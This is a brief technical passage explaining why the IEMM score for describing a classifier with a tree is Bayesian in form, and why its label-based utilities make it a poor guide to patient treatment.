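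IEMM's score is Bayesian in form because it is an ordinary expected utility that treats the masses as probabilities of the classifier's labels. A Bayesian could accept it as a measure of how well a tree describes a classifier but reject it as a guide to treatment, because its utilities are assigned to labels rather than to patient outcomes.
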